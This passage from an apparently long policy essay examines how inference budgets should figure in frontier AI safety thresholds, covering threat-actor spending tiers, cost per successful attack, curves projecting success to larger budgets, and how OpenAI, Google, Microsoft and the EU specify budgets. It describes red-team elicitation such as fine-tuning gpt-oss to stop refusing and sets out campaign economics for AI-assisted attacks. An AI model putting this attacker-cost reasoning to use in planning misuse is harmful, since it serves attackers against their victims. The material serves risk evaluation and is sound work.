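The framework can reduce this problem by listing the minimum search in advance. It could require developers to divide the same total budget into one long run, ten runs and a hundred runs, test each division with at least two scaffolds, and let an outside tester add a few setups. The result would still be a lower bound, but an auditor could check that the developer had run the required tests. This would cost several times as much as testing at a single fixed point, so it makes sense to try the least expensive divisions first and stop as soon as one crosses the threshold.

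### A budget for ranking and a budget for clearance

The arguments from comparability and testing cost support a fixed budget for comparing models. If every tester spent $100 a run, the results would be comparable and the tests affordable, and $100 would be a fine choice as long as it separated the models. But it would be a poor basis for calling any of them safe, because neither argument takes into account who might attack or how much they could spend. The argument from commitment has the same weakness, because a budget that was too low when the developer set it is still too low at release.

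The arguments from meaning and accessibility do concern what someone could accomplish with the model, and they support a cap on total spending, set according to which threat actors worry the developer. AISI likewise says that policymakers and developers need estimates of a model's maximum capability rather than its score at one fixed budget.

A cheap test with a fixed budget is still useful as a warning. If a model scores 50% at $100, anyone with more money can do at least as well by spending the same $100, so the developer can apply safeguards without testing further. If it scores only 2%, the developer has learned very little about what the model could do for $40,000.

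## Adversaries who can spend more than the budget

A model that stays below a threshold at a budget of *B* may cross it at 100*B*, and some actors can spend that much. For example, a developer with a 50% success threshold and a $1,000 cap would clear the hypothetical model, but a criminal group with $100,000 to spend would succeed with it more than half the time.

Raising the cap doesn't remove the problem, because somebody can usually spend 100 times the new amount. A $100,000 cap leaves out an actor with $10 million, and a $10 million cap leaves out the few states that could spend $1 billion. The developer has to decide which actors its threshold covers, based on how much money they have, what that money would buy, and how much the model adds to what they can already do.

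### How much money threat actors have

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes threat actors by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang based the five money tiers on what past attackers spent, converted to 2026 dollars.

| Tier | Money | A case Zhang places there |
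|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British MP in 2010 (at most about $75) |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | An attempt to bomb German trains in 2006 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000) |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the ransomware group Conti |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make sarin, a nerve agent (about $69 million) |

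Most known terrorist plots belong in the low-budget tiers near the top of the table. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. There are few records of expensive operations, and Zhang calls the highest-budget tier preliminary.

These figures are what attackers spent, which may be less than they could have spent. A bomber who paid $5,000 for materials may have had more money but nothing useful to buy with it. If extra inference reliably raised the chance of success, the same person might spend more. But the figures cover whole operations, and inference would be only part of the cost.

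In 2024 the research organisation RAND published another scale, for AI companies that want to protect their model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its five categories.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professionals making opportunistic attacks | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
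| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading cyber institutions, standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top cyber institutions, highest-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The RAND budgets may leave less for inference than they seem to. If the total includes pay, a $10 million operation with 100 people has $100,000 per person for the year, and most of that would go to salaries. An operation built around AI could employ fewer people and buy more tokens, but it could still spend at most $10 million on inference.

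RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 operations a year in the $10 million category. It also cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Brown estimates that a state could easily spend $10 million on inference, which would be about 0.3% of the American budget and 1% to 3% of the North Korean one. Spending that much seems plausible for an important target, but not for a routine one.

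At the other end of the scale, an amateur's $1,000 would pay for about a hundred of AISI's 50-million-token runs.

Sometimes time limits an actor more than money does. One of Zhang's example profiles is a criminal gang of five with $50,000 to $1 million but no more than a week. In that time, the gang could complete only three consecutive runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, at a total cost of about $1,300. It could spend the rest of its money on parallel runs, but no run could last longer than a week.

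### What a seven-figure adversary achieved

OpenAI simulated a well-funded adversary before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. To imitate this adversary, the researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser and at capture-the-flag hacking tasks.

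In biology, the extra training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No version of the model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

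Extra inference didn't help much either. Taking the most common of several answers didn't improve the biology scores, and none of the additional methods tried on the hacking tasks added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set.

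Newer models may benefit far more from a large budget, because they have partly overcome the weaknesses that often made gpt-oss fail, such as wasting time on long-running commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon. The scores are less useful than the researchers' method, which was to state how much money the adversary had and then try to use it as the adversary would.

An actor can divide its money between training and inference, so a budget in a threshold should cover both. The cost of training matters less the more the actor uses the resulting model, because it is spread over more successes. A $1 million training bill adds $1 million to the cost of a single success, but only $500 per success if there are 2,000.

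### One run and a whole campaign

An actor who can keep trying cares more about the cost per success than about the success rate of one run. If each run costs *x* and has a success rate of *s*(*x*), the cost per success is *x*/*s*(*x*).

In Irregular's own tests, reported in *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that developers should treat a challenge as practically solved when success is this affordable.

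The estimate of $965 per success may be too high. Successful runs on that challenge cost $7.15 on average because they ended as soon as the model reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. If every success came within the first $10, stopping all runs at $10 would reduce the cost per success to at most $240.

A test with no successes also sets a lower bound on the cost per success. If all *n* runs fail and the runs are independent, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The cost per success is the cost per run divided by the success rate, so it is at least about a third of the total spent on the test. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the tester abandoned after $2. The first result rules out a cost per success below about $3,300, while the second rules out almost nothing. To rule out a cost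 per success below $10 million by this method, a developer would have to spend about $30 million without a single success.

With $100 runs, the invented model's cost per success is at its lowest, $5,000. An actor with $10 million who doesn't mind which targets they hit would choose runs of that size. They could buy 100,000 of them and expect about 2,000 successes if the attempts are independent.

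An actor who needs one particular target may get only a few attempts. Irregular points out that a failed attack on a live system can alert the defenders or close off that line of attack for good. The last column below assumes that the actor gets three independent attempts before this happens.

| Budget per run | Expected successes from $10 million, any target (invented) | Chance of success within three attempts, one target (invented) |
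|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| $100 | 2,000 | 6% |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 27% |
| $10,000 | 350 | 73% |
| $100,000 | 60 | 94% |

Three $100,000 runs cost $300,000, which is 3% of the actor's money. Each success costs about 33 times as much on average as it would with $100 runs, but those runs are nearly useless against this target.

Wallace and colleagues similarly think their 367 tries may be feasible for a well-resourced actor working offline, such as one searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. An attack on a guarded target can include both kinds of work, and the actor can repeat the offline part as often as it can afford.

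The figure of 2,000 successes depends on the generous assumptions that the actor has enough different targets, since breaking into the same system twice gains it little, and that each target is as easy as the test task. If attempts tend to fail together, the average is still 2,000 but the outcome is much less certain. In the extreme case, the model breaks into either every target or none, so the actor has a 2% chance of 100,000 successes and a 98% chance of none.

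A developer with a $100 cap on each run would measure a 2% success rate and clear this model, even though it could be used in a campaign with thousands of victims. A cap on total spending is better, but the chance of at least one success doesn't show the scale of a campaign. With $100 runs, that chance is already above 99% at a total of $30,000, where the expected number of successes is six. Raising the total to $10 million barely changes the chance but multiplies the expected number of successes by more than 300. The threshold should therefore limit the expected number of successes for harms that add up across victims. The chance of at least one success is the better measure when a single success would be catastrophic.

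### What the model adds for a rich actor

Rich actors have other ways to do harm, so a model may add little to what they can already do. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state pays to carry it out. States build tools and infrastructure once and reuse them, so each further attack costs them much less. A state that already has a cheap way into a target doesn't need to pay for $100,000 model runs.

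The relevant comparison is between the harm an actor could expect to cause with the model and without it. Suppose a state has a 55% chance of breaking into a particular target with its own staff and a 60% chance with the invented model, so the model adds only 5 percentage points. Suppose the same staff could also break into 100 ordinary systems a year. Spending $10 million on $100 runs of the model would add about 2,000 successful break-ins. The argument that a state already has other means of attack therefore works well for the single target but not for the campaign, because the state can run more copies of the model than it can find skilled staff.

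Irregular similarly notes that expert, well-resourced actors already attack specific targets, and that the bigger change would come if less capable actors could carry out many complex attacks at once. But well-resourced actors can also attack more widely. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI can make the hardest steps of an attack cheap enough to use broadly instead of selectively, even if the model can't complete the whole attack. A state with skilled staff could give the model the slow steps and do the rest itself. A test that requires the model to complete the attack alone would understate how much it helps such an actor.

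Defenders may not be able to keep up by spending more on inference themselves. *Beyond Success Rate*, which compares offensive and defensive security agents, finds that success in investigating security alerts depends more on disciplined tool use than on the reasoning budget alone.

Some rich actors have no good alternative to the model. Zhang cites research identifying tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work, as a major constraint on weapons programmes. A wealthy group without experienced scientists might gain more from a capable model than a state with an established programme would.

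A developer that considers only the risk a release adds can also miss a gradual increase in danger. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models, which makes sense because withholding it would do little if people could already download an equally dangerous model. But they warn that a series of releases, each adding little risk, could take open models to the High or Critical level. A developer should therefore consider both how dangerous a model is and how much risk it adds.

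### Spending that a provider can see

The provider of a closed model can see how much each customer spends. It can set limits, check the identity of large customers and investigate suspicious use. A $10 million bill for hacking would be hard to overlook. But many legitimate customers spend $10,000, so to detect misuse at that level the provider would also have to look at what the model was doing.

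These controls could justify less concern about very large budgets, but a developer shouldn't count them when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the developer assumes that monitoring will stop anyone from spending over $10,000, it might set the cap at $10,000 and conclude that the model needs no special safeguards. The framework then wouldn't require the monitoring that the conclusion depended on. It is better to base the cap on how much money the actor has and count monitoring as one of the safeguards required when a model crosses the threshold.

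None of these controls work on public or stolen weights, because the actor runs the model on its own hardware. The actors who can spend the most on inference are often also the most able to steal a model, and RAND devised its categories to describe that threat. Monitoring therefore works better against a small criminal group than against a major state.

Zhang's survey of safety frameworks quotes Google DeepMind's view that the low- to medium-resourced actors likely to get the most help with biological weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of model theft at the level of RAND's crime-syndicate category. If that is right, controls on a closed model are more useful against biological misuse than against state hacking.

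### Work that more inference can't do

When the work is physical, increasing the inference budget a hundredfold doesn't increase the danger a hundredfold, because laboratory results still take time. The biology results for gpt-oss are consistent with this, although the test questions covered knowledge and troubleshooting, not real experiments.

An actor with $10 million can hire scientists and pay for a laboratory, but that takes time and leaves less money for inference. For a biological threshold, the developer should state the staff, equipment and time it assumes, as well as the inference budget. Otherwise it might test a model with $10 million of inference to represent an actor who would have spent most of that money on a laboratory.

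The most worrying biological threat actor may have little money. Another of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who already has the relevant training, less than $1,000, access to a university laboratory and one to six months to work. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps such a person plan, using experts instead of novices as participants. The developer would learn little about this threat by raising the inference budget a hundredfold.

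### The developer's own spending

For thresholds on automating AI research, the main spender is the developer. A model could speed up the development of its successors entirely inside the company, before anyone else has access to it. The developer should therefore test the model with the inference budget it would use for its own research projects.

Wallace and colleagues don't provide evidence on the self-improvement threshold. They left it out because they judged gpt-oss to be far below the High level and thought a little further training was unlikely to change that. This was reasonable for a model outsiders would download, but we can learn little from their work about what a developer could do with its best model and its own data centres.

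Retries affect research differently from hacking because a developer gains little when the model solves the same problem twice. The developer needs many different tasks and a way to check the results. Suppose it spends $100 million a year running the invented model on research tasks of equal difficulty. At $10,000 a run, it could try 10,000 tasks and expect to complete 3,500. At $100 a run, it could make a million attempts and expect 20,000 successes, but only if it had enough tasks and could sort the successes from 980,000 failures. If checking each attempt took a researcher an hour, each cheap run would really cost far more than $100.

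A developer has to guess what an outside attacker might spend, but it knows and controls its own spending. It could test the model with a budget *B* of $100,000 per project and promise not to exceed that amount internally without another test, so for this threshold *B* could limit use as well as testing. An auditor could check the promise against the company's computing records.

The limit should also cover total spending across all projects, because a thousand modest ones might speed up AI development more than one large one. The developer should count computing it isn't billed for, since a company running its own model doesn't pay the public price per token. The promise limits only the developer's own use, so if someone steals the weights, the thief's budget becomes relevant too.

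### Budgets matched to actors

A developer can respond to the original objection by setting several budgets and stating which actor each represents. The table applies four of RAND's budgets to the invented model, assuming for simplicity that each actor spends the whole amount on inference. The middle columns give the chance of success for an actor who gets one attempt and for one who can retry freely. The last column gives the most successes an actor who can choose any target could expect.

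| Actor and total budget | One attempt (invented) | At least one success with retries (invented) | Expected successes, any target (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, $1,000 | 10% | 18% | 0.2 |
| Lone professional, $10,000 | 35% | 87% | 2 |
| Crime syndicate, $1 million | At least 60% | Nearly 100% | 200 |
| Leading cyber institution, $10 million | At least 60% | Nearly 100% | 2,000 |

The model crosses a 50% threshold at $10,000 if the actor can retry and at $1 million if it gets only one attempt. The retry figures again assume that attempts are independent. A lower threshold would suit amateurs because, as RAND notes about theft, the chance that at least one of many actors succeeds is higher than the chance that any single operation does.

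The safeguards should depend on the lowest budget at which the model crosses. One possible set is as follows.

| Model crosses at | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Keep the weights private, protect them against state hackers and tell the government what it found |
| $1 million | Also check the identity of large customers and review their use |
| $10,000 | Also block dangerous requests by default and monitor every account for misuse |
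| $1,000 | Also restrict the dangerous ability to a small group of vetted users |

Any actor can spend less than its full budget, so a model that crosses the threshold at $10,000 also crosses it at $1 million and $10 million. Each row of the table therefore adds its safeguards to those in the rows above. The invented model would need the first three sets of safeguards for attacks that allow retries, but only the first two for attacks that allow a single attempt.

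A developer may not be able to provide all the security this requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect the techniques behind AI models, which are harder to secure than the weights. They judge that a company could probably stop crime syndicates without completely changing how it operates. Stopping leading state institutions would require major sacrifices in how researchers work and might require government help. If a developer can't protect its weights from such an actor, it should assume the actor can run the model without any limits set by the provider.

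A developer can test for a $10 million campaign without spending $10 million. About 1,000 runs at $100 each would cost $100,000 and produce around 20 successes if the true rate is 2%, which is enough to roughly estimate the cost per success. Longer runs are more expensive. Twenty runs at $1 million each would cost $20 million, so the developer would have to estimate the result from smaller budgets. The developer should also allow for attackers with better scaffolds or cheaper computing, which is why Irregular recommends adding a buffer to the measured cost.

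Zhang proposes that developers publish a profile of the relevant actors in their safety frameworks and explain, with each model release, how the tests matched it. Independent auditors would check both. Most frameworks describe actors in terms like "well-resourced" without giving an amount. In Zhang's survey of twelve developers, only the coding company Magic names a sum, $1 million of compute. The profiles would need to be revised as attackers change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends regular updates to cyber threat models to reflect new kinds of attack and shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders.

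These four budgets still leave out the handful of operations on which a state might spend up to $1 billion. A developer may reasonably decide that it can't test for them and that such a state has other means anyway, but it should say so in the framework. Readers would then know that "not crossed" applies only to adversaries who can spend up to $10 million.

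## Estimating what a model could do above the tested budget

A developer will rarely pay for enough $1 million runs to find out what its model could do at that budget. Noam Brown suggests testing at budgets the developer can afford and projecting the results to higher ones. Projection also avoids some danger, because a test can itself cause harm, as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in did.

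To make a projection, the developer runs the model many times at each of several budgets, perhaps $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and records the success rates. The hardest step is choosing a type of curve to fit to those rates. The developer extends the fitted curve to the budget in the threshold, then estimates how wrong the projection could be by refitting the curve to random resamples of the runs and by trying other types of curve. It compares the whole range of projections with the threshold.

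### Treating a large budget as many small ones

The simplest projection assumes that a bigger budget only buys more attempts and applies the retry formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the invented model, which has a 2% success rate at $100, the formula gives about 18% at $1,000 and 87% at $10,000. The invented success rates for single runs at those budgets are only 10% and 35%.

One long run may not do as well as many short ones. But a model that can recognise success could use a $10,000 run to make a hundred fresh attempts. If those attempts were independent, the model would do as well as the formula predicts, so a success rate of 35% suggests that the formula overestimates what this model can do.

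One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the 2% is an average over many targets, and the model breaks into a tenth of them on 20% of attempts and never breaks into the rest. Ten attempts per target raise the average to about 9%, and a hundred raise it to 10%, where it stays. The formula is correct for each target, so the error comes from applying it to the average. The model also repeats failed approaches on a single target, so ten attempts may include only two or three different ideas.

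The gap can be much larger with real models. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an older coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Applied to the average one-attempt success rate, the formula gives practically 100% for 250 attempts. A small Google model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula gives about 86%.

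The formula can also underestimate what a model could do, because it assumes that nobody learns from failed attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues kept every attempt separate and expected that showing a model its earlier attempts might help. An attacker who reads the error messages and changes approach could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### A scaling law for repeated attempts

Bradley Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solves. Coverage *c* often followed a simple law in the number of attempts *k*:

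*c* ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the data, and both are negative when coverage rises with more attempts. Under this law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the logarithm of coverage by the same factor. If one tenfold increase raises coverage from 2% to 10%, the natural logarithm of coverage goes from −3.91 to −2.30, which is 0.59 times as large. The next tenfold increase would bring the logarithm to −1.36, which corresponds to 26% coverage.

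The law is less exact than those relating a model's performance to its training compute, and it fits poorly on a set of formal mathematical proofs. However, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways along the log scale. A developer might therefore hope to test an older model at very large budgets and use the shape of its curve to estimate the new model's.

That would be risky, because AISI finds that the curves of newer models change shape as well as moving up. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing compute among agents, treats the rate of improvement as dependent on the model, prompts, tools and type of task. It recommends measuring that rate in the range of interest, which for a safety threshold is the range the developer can't afford to test.

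Coverage also counts a problem as solved if any one of the model's answers is correct. When Bradley Brown and colleagues raised the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three common ways of picking one answer, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A developer who projected coverage would estimate the model's potential about right but badly overestimate what a user without an answer key could get from it.

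Automatic checks help, but they also make mistakes. Of the software problems, 11.3% had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, so a wrong solution can pass by luck if the model tries often enough. Better selection may close some of the gap. A small pilot in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* suggests a language model can pick out many of the good answers on some benchmarks. For a biological threshold, the tester should project the success rate of the answers the assumed threat actor would choose.

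### How well forecasts have worked

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the scaling law comes from. The retry formula held for each problem separately, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average improves more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates and remain unsolved after many attempts. If the share of problems with a success rate near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*d* − 1) when *p* is small, then −log *c* falls in proportion to *k*^(−*d*).

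Long-range forecasts therefore depend on the hardest problems, which a small test measures worst. In 100 attempts, a model will usually fail every time on both a problem it solves once in a thousand tries and one it solves once in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating how difficulty is distributed across all the problems, including those with no successes, and calculating the forecast from that distribution. On simulated data, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than ordinary curve fitting to estimate the rate of improvement equally well.

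*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested several forecasting methods on sets of 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem. Each method used a small part of the record to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts, and the paper compared these forecasts with the rest of the record. A common method, which fits a straight line to success and attempts on log scales, often predicted impossible success rates above 100%. The earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success rates at large numbers of attempts, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. The most accurate method fitted a flexible distribution of difficulty directly to the counts of successes and failures, and used more attempts on the hardest problems.

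Kazdan and colleagues assume that a model's chance of solving a given problem is the same on every attempt. They say this excludes agents that reflect on their failures or repair code after running it. Most of the agents that a cyber threshold is meant to cover work this way. They also note that leading developers need forecasts that extend several orders of magnitude further than theirs.

Another kind of forecast concerns rare harmful answers. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote many prompts asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances and measured how likely each prompt was to work. They took the ten most effective prompts in a small set and extended the trend to a much larger set. Of their misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of tests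 on the single most effective prompt, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

A tenfold error is tolerable if it means mistaking a one-in-a-million risk for one in a hundred thousand, but it makes an estimate useless for a 50% threshold, where it could turn 50% into 5%. Jones and colleagues also assume that users don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers, but a determined attacker would.

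*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), published in September, tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scores solutions with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving across the whole range, but their gain per tenfold increase rose to a peak and then declined. A straight line fitted to a developer's tests will therefore overestimate what the model can do with more tokens if the tests fall on the steepest part of the curve, and underestimate it if they fall before that part.

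### How the curve decides the verdict

Suppose the invented model's developer has tested it at $100 and $1,000, found success rates of 2% and 10%, and wants to know whether its success rate would cross 50% under a $100,000 cap. The table shows three reasonable curves through those two points, next to the rates assumed throughout. The last column gives the budget at which each reaches 50%.

| Curve through the $100 and $1,000 results (invented) | $10,000 | $100,000 | Budget for 50% |
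|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log spending | 18% | 26% | $100 million |
| Scaling law for repeated attempts | 26% | 45% | About $180,000 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 38% | 77% | About $20,000 |
| Assumed rates | 35% | 60% | About $40,000 |

The straight line in log spending adds 8 percentage points to the success rate for each tenfold increase in spending. The log-odds line multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4 for each tenfold increase, because the odds are 1 to 49 at $100 and 1 to 9 at $1,000. A developer would clear the model using either of the first two curves, but not using the log-odds line. The straight line's estimate of the price of reaching 50% is about 5,000 times the log-odds line's estimate.

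All three curves pass exactly through both points, so the data don't favor any of them. A straight line in log spending matches what AISI saw on its cyber tasks, but it must eventually fail because it rises past 100%. A log-odds line stays below 100%, but it assumes that success approaches 100% with enough money, which is false if some targets are impossible for the model.

Checking the curves against earlier results may not help either. When the curves are fitted to the $10 and $100 results, they predict rates of 4%, 11% and 29% at $1,000, where the assumed rate is 10%. The scaling law's prediction of 11% is the closest, but a developer who chose the scaling law for that reason would then clear the model at $100,000.

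A third test point helps much more. If the developer also tests at $10,000, finds 35% and refits the three curves to the results from the two largest budgets, the estimates at $100,000 become 60%, 62% and 72%, all now above the threshold. The extra runs cost a tenth as much as the same number of runs at the full cap.

Even then, the curves can agree and all be wrong, because they share the same measurements. With a true rate of 35%, there is about a 12% chance of four or fewer successes in twenty runs. Four successes would be a measured rate of 20%, from which the same three curves would give 30%, 32% and 36%. The stated uncertainty has to include both the choice of curve and chance variation in the runs.

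### Abilities that don't appear in small runs

A developer can't project a model's success rate at larger budgets if it never succeeds in testing. If the invented model gets 100 runs at $10 and 50 runs at $100, none of them will succeed about a third of the time. Some models really can't do the task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a family of small models called Pythia solved no competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts. But a short test can't easily distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that needs a larger budget before it succeeds at all.

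Success rates on tasks with many steps can rise suddenly as the token budget grows. If an attack has 32 steps and the model completes each one 90% of the time, independently, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% a step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98% it finishes 52%. A modest gain in reliability from using more tokens to check each step could therefore look like a new ability. Testers can get earlier warning by also recording how many steps each run completes and projecting that number to larger budgets, although a single step that the model can't do would still stop every attack.

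The test set-up can also cause success to level off too early. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an apparent plateau may come from a limit on the number of turns, a timeout, or a scaffold that handles the model's limited memory badly. The experiment's scaffold used a second model to judge when answers were repeating, and the paper warns that this judgement may be more reliable on some benchmarks than on others.

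A tester should therefore check why the failed runs stopped. On TerminalBench, about 34% of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens, compared with 6% on FrontierMath. A larger budget might help runs that ran out of tokens. It will change little if most runs end because the model keeps repeating itself, but a better scaffold or a fresh start might help. On HealthBench, for example, ten short runs did far better than one long one. A flat curve is weak evidence of a limit until the tester has tried both a better scaffold and fresh starts.

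### Runs that last for months

Long runs create a separate problem, which Noam Brown raises in his slides. He imagines a model with an enormous memory that works for months, and says the only sure way to know what it would do after the first month is to run it for a month.

Projecting from short runs means assuming that an agent will work the same way throughout a long one. But over a month, an agent could build up notes and tools that make it more capable, or gradually lose sight of its instructions. Either change might not be visible after a day. Thirty one-day runs in parallel would cost about as much as one thirty-day run but would not show how the agent behaves in the fourth week. A month is about 17 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy.

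Few developers will delay every release by months to find out what a model can do in a run that long. They could instead run the previous model for that long, which would at least show what kinds of problems arise. Newer models tend to make better use of long runs, though. For a closed model, a developer could also limit customers' runs to the longest duration it has tested and extend the limit as longer tests finish. Like a spending limit, this safeguard wouldn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

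### Minimum informative budgets

AISI bases its minimum informative budgets on a model's reach, which it defines in its experiments as the share of tasks the model solves in at least two independent runs, so that a single lucky success doesn't count. It treats a budget as large enough once more compute no longer increases reach. AISI reports reach and reliability at each budget to distinguish a weak model from one tested with too little compute.

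In July 2026, AISI listed as an open question whether lower-budget runs can predict high-budget performance. It said it was developing methods to do so and that a paper on breaking down the curves was forthcoming. *When Agents Slow Down*, which appeared two months later, suggests caution about those methods because a slope measured at moderate budgets may not hold at higher ones.

AISI found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, which gives a starting point for estimates. If a model needs at least 1 million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour, the estimated relationship implies that it needs about 13 million to 40 million for a 40-hour task. A model given only 5 million tokens would probably fail the longer task whatever its ability. The estimate is crude because token use varies widely around this trend.

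Reach can also level off before it rises again. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who compared full completions at 5 million and 20 million would have seen none at either budget and might have concluded that more compute was useless. The tasks in the check should therefore include some that take people as long as the dangerous task does. The rule about lucky successes makes sense for measuring progress but needs care when judging risk, because an attack that works in one run out of five is a serious danger when each run costs a few hundred dollars.

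### Choosing a safety margin

A developer can allow for these errors by projecting to a larger budget than the one in its threshold. In the invented example, the scaling law estimates that a 50% success rate costs about $180,000, between four and five times the assumed figure of $40,000. With a fivefold margin, the developer would project to $500,000 instead of $100,000 and get 58%, so the model would cross the threshold. With the straight line in log spending, the developer would need a thousandfold margin to reach the same result. No sensible margin can correct an error that large, so the developer should fit several curves.

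A developer should base the size of the margin on its own record of projections. Noam Brown suggests that capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Published estimates have prices falling far more slowly, but even at slower rates a developer could soon afford to test last year's projections directly. It could compare the projected and actual prices for each past model and choose a margin that would have prevented nearly all the mistaken clearances. It should count mistaken clearances separately from false alarms, because a false alarm slows down legitimate users while a mistaken clearance releases a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues' better method still gave estimates that were too low about a third of the time, so a developer should not clear a model on a central estimate with no margin.

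The record will be short at first, and the next model may improve in a way the previous ones didn't. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* recommends attaching the conditions to every safety claim. For the invented model, the developer might report 10% measured at $1,000 and 26% to 77% projected at $100,000. That range includes the 50% threshold, so the developer would have to pay for a larger test or apply the safeguards without one.

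## What safety frameworks and laws now say about budgets

Safety frameworks usually don't set the budget at which a model should be judged, so a developer with a projected success rate of 26% to 77% at $100,000 usually couldn't tell from its framework whether that budget counts. The larger companies describe a type of attacker or a team of human researchers, and let whoever runs the test decide how much to spend.

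The table uses the kinds of rule defined earlier to sort OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Text | What it specifies | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for cybersecurity | The attack, and that no human helps | No stated budget |
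| Google, automation of AI research | Costs comparable with a human team's | Parity with human cost |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Budget cap without an amount |
| Microsoft, elicitation | The resources of the relevant actors | Budget cap without an amount |
| EU Code, elicitation | What people misusing the model could realistically get from it | Budget cap without an amount |

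None of these rules uses a fixed budget or a plateau score. Google's rule on AI research comes closest to giving a number, since anyone who knows what a research team costs can work out the ceiling.

### OpenAI's wording and the tests of Astra

OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. When it designated Astra in September 2026, it still used the framework's Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word. The first of the definition's two criteria requires exploits "without human intervention", and neither criterion mentions cost.

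Cost does appear elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same threat actor could not already cause it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. A model that made a known attack much cheaper could therefore be a reason to track a category. But cost has no role in deciding whether a model has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

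Under the framework, OpenAI also aims for its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. A budget cap rests on the same reasoning, but the framework doesn't state the size of the adversary's budget. OpenAI sets warning scores in advance for its automated tests, but a warning score without a budget leaves the same gap as the invented 50% threshold.

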